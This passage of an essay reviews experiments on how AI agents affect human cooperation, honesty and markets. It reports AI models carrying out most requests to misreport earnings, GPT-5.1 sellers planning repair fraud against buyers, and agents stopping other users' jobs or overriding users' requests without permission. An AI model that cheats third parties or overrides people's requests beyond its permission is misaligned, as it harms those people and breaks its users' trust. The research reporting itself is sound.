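Krier imagines agents handling "a million micro-transactions in the background", which would weaken the second step. An offer of fifty cents for moving a sofa can seem insulting only to someone who hears about it. If the offer goes to an agent, and the agent's owner sees only a monthly total, a small payment is much less likely to change how the owner thinks about a particular favour.

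But hiding the price also makes it harder to see who is being kind. Suppose half the people on a street turn their music down at ten o'clock out of consideration, and the other half because their agents accepted 40 cents. A neighbour who hears the street go quiet can't tell who was paid. Paid blood donors create the same problem for unpaid ones. Conditional cooperators would lose some of their evidence about how considerate other people are.

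An experiment that Christakis describes shows how much people respond to that kind of evidence. It divided 1,024 people into 64 groups, and more than 60 percent at first contributed to something that benefited everyone. The researchers then added a few bots, which the players took for people. When the bots contributed nothing, the players eventually stopped cooperating altogether. Cooperative bots made people kinder than they otherwise would have been.

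It isn't clear how the players would have reacted if they had known about the bots. They might have ignored the bots, or they might have assumed that a selfish bot has a selfish owner.

Hidden trading also weakens the civilising view. An Arsi herder at the market in Dodola has to decide which strangers to trust, and may learn something about honesty from doing it. Someone whose AI agent buys the cow learns much less. History alone therefore can't support the fifth step in the table, because trade may not make people fairer to strangers if they never deal with any.

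### Losing practice

If AI agents settle the small conflicts between people, people may get worse at settling them themselves. The closest evidence comes from driving experiments. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied pairs of people playing repeated games of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and at least one has to swerve to avoid a crash. The fair solution is to take turns swerving.

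Christakis reports that people who had let a machine decide when to swerve were later less likely to take turns, and crashed more often, when they drove without it. Automatic steering and automatic braking had different effects, and Shirado and colleagues think this is because some assistance supports people's decisions and some replaces them. By that logic, an agent that helps someone write a polite note to a noisy neighbour may harm cooperation less than one that settles the complaint on its own.

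In a later experiment, reported in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues had 240 people interact in pairs. Some steered robot cars remotely through a real space and others steered virtual cars, with or without automatic steering. The real setting led people to communicate more and to return favours. Automatic steering made them focus more on their own interests, and when a pair had both, Shirado and colleagues found that automatic steering had the stronger effect.

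These experiments are about people, and the first one checks whether a change lasts after the assistance is taken away. But none of them involved buying or selling. They suggest that the danger comes from handing over the decision, and agents could make that common with or without prices.

Meaning Alignment cites similar evidence about individual work. After about ten minutes of AI help with maths and reading, people did worse and gave up sooner without it. Getting along with a neighbour is a different skill, and people could still practise it with friends, relatives and colleagues.

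### Asking a machine to cheat

People can also behave differently when they delegate a task. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each spot reported. Some reported the results themselves, and the others told a machine how to report them.

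| How people gave their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for training the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same. A dial with seven settings offers more ways to be slightly dishonest than a single report does, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

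Some researchers think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to say exactly what a machine should do. If someone turns a dial towards profit, the machine can lie without being told to. Similarly, buyers in some markets can ask for a low price without asking how the seller achieves it.

People may not ask for more cheating just because they are instructing a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask for more from an AI than from a human agent. In another version, people reported their earnings and paid a 35 percent tax to the Red Cross. Those who instructed a machine intended to declare 83 percent of their income on average, compared with 85 percent for those who instructed a person.

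The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 60 percent of such requests in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the dice experiment. So dishonesty could increase a lot even if people's requests stayed the same, because AI agents would refuse fewer of them.

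The models in this part of the study date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions worked best at stopping the cheating, but someone would have to write one for every task.

Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. This is a problem for Krier's expectation that competition will turn agents into "powerful and loyal advocates for their users", because an agent that is loyal to its user may be willing to cheat others. Krier would have the law forbid fraud, but the law rarely deals with small, everyday dishonesty.

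Other experiments have found that delegating decisions to a program can improve behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when a program they had set up played for them. Groups that had to reach a shared target or risk losing money also succeeded more often when they delegated. A likely reason is that people who decide in advance can't react angrily to what someone else just did.

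But Han and colleagues also report that the gains in the shared-target experiments were very unequal, and that most participants would have preferred to play for themselves. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74 percent wanted to do the task themselves next time. So people may delegate less to AI than either side expects.

### Markets where the traders are AI models

When AI agents trade on people's behalf, honesty may depend less on the people's character than on the instructions their agents receive. Erlei and Meub (2026) tested this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using simulated markets in which every buyer and seller was a copy of the AI model GPT-5.1.

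The markets resembled car repair, where the mechanic knows what is wrong and the customer doesn't. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a small or a big problem and gained 10 if the seller fixed it. A small repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a big repair cost 6 and fixed either kind.

Say a buyer with a big problem pays 8 for a big repair. An honest seller earns 2 (8 minus 6), and the buyer also gains 2 (10 minus 8). A dishonest seller who does the small repair but charges for the big one earns 6, while the buyer loses 8. The seller earns 4 more from the fraud, and the buyer is 10 worse off.

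In markets with a single round and no rules against fraud, sellers always planned to cheat in this way if they had no stated goal or were told to maximise their own payoff. Telling them to care only about fairness, or about the combined payoff, removed nearly all the fraud. But Erlei and Meub also told every model to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged it to treat the market as a game to win.

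Sellers kept cheating over the 16 rounds, although prices fell and most buyers were taking part within a few rounds. When sellers had no stated goal, letting buyers recognise them from earlier rounds raised total earnings from $234 to $322, as the civilising view would predict. But when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, it lowered earnings from about $15 a round to $9.75, because buyers kept going back to sellers who cheated them as long as the price was low.

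*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites tests in which every language model defected in every social dilemma unless formal mechanisms supported cooperation. Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without such mechanisms. If agents like these replaced people in everyday dealings, cooperation could decline even if people themselves stayed the same.

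Agents can also bring people's norms into a market. Erlei and Meub cite an experiment in which people instructed agents to negotiate for them, and fair splits were common, as they are among people. In another experiment, human sellers who cared about their customers could win business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to an agent whose instructions customers could read. An agent's owner may be able to show customers that it has been instructed to treat them fairly, whereas a human seller like Samuel Ricard's honest merchant can only promise to do so.

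Software also has no natural limit on how many deals it can make. In the vaccine experiments, nearly every harmful trade went ahead once traders had no limit. The limits on individual trades that helped in the laboratory would have to apply to the combined trades of all of one owner's agents.

### One agent for each person

Agents can also serve a group poorly without cheating anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested five AI models in 77 scenarios, all with simulated users. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome, when agents in the teams could message each other.

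| Task | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Getting code approved before a deadline | 81% | 92% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | 71% | 84% |

In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness doesn't seem to have been the main problem, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears against Krier's idea that everyone should have a personal agent. In the budget task, many agents never did anything. For one GPT model, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent when the team grew from four agents to sixteen. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' score from 71 to 95 percent, above that of the single agent.

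The agents also didn't use prices. They divided the budget by sending messages, and often failed to put the most valuable work first. Krier might say that prices are meant to solve this problem, since a user with an urgent job could have paid the others to wait. The experiment shows that giving everyone an agent isn't enough, but it doesn't test whether a market among the agents would have done better.

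A second set of simulations shows the difference between goodwill and coordination more clearly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents decided which members would request a shared resource, and could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed 6 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Agents requested the resource almost equally often in both cases, but groups with different numbers did better because the numbers helped them divide up the work.

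A good result for the group can also hide bad treatment of its members. In the budget task, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so judging the agents only by their results would favor the ones that overrode other people.

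Similarly, when agents arranged meals and trips, at least one of them made a change that went against a user's request in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model. For example, an agent might remove a dish from a shared order. A real user whose dish was removed might blame the software or the friend whose agent removed it.
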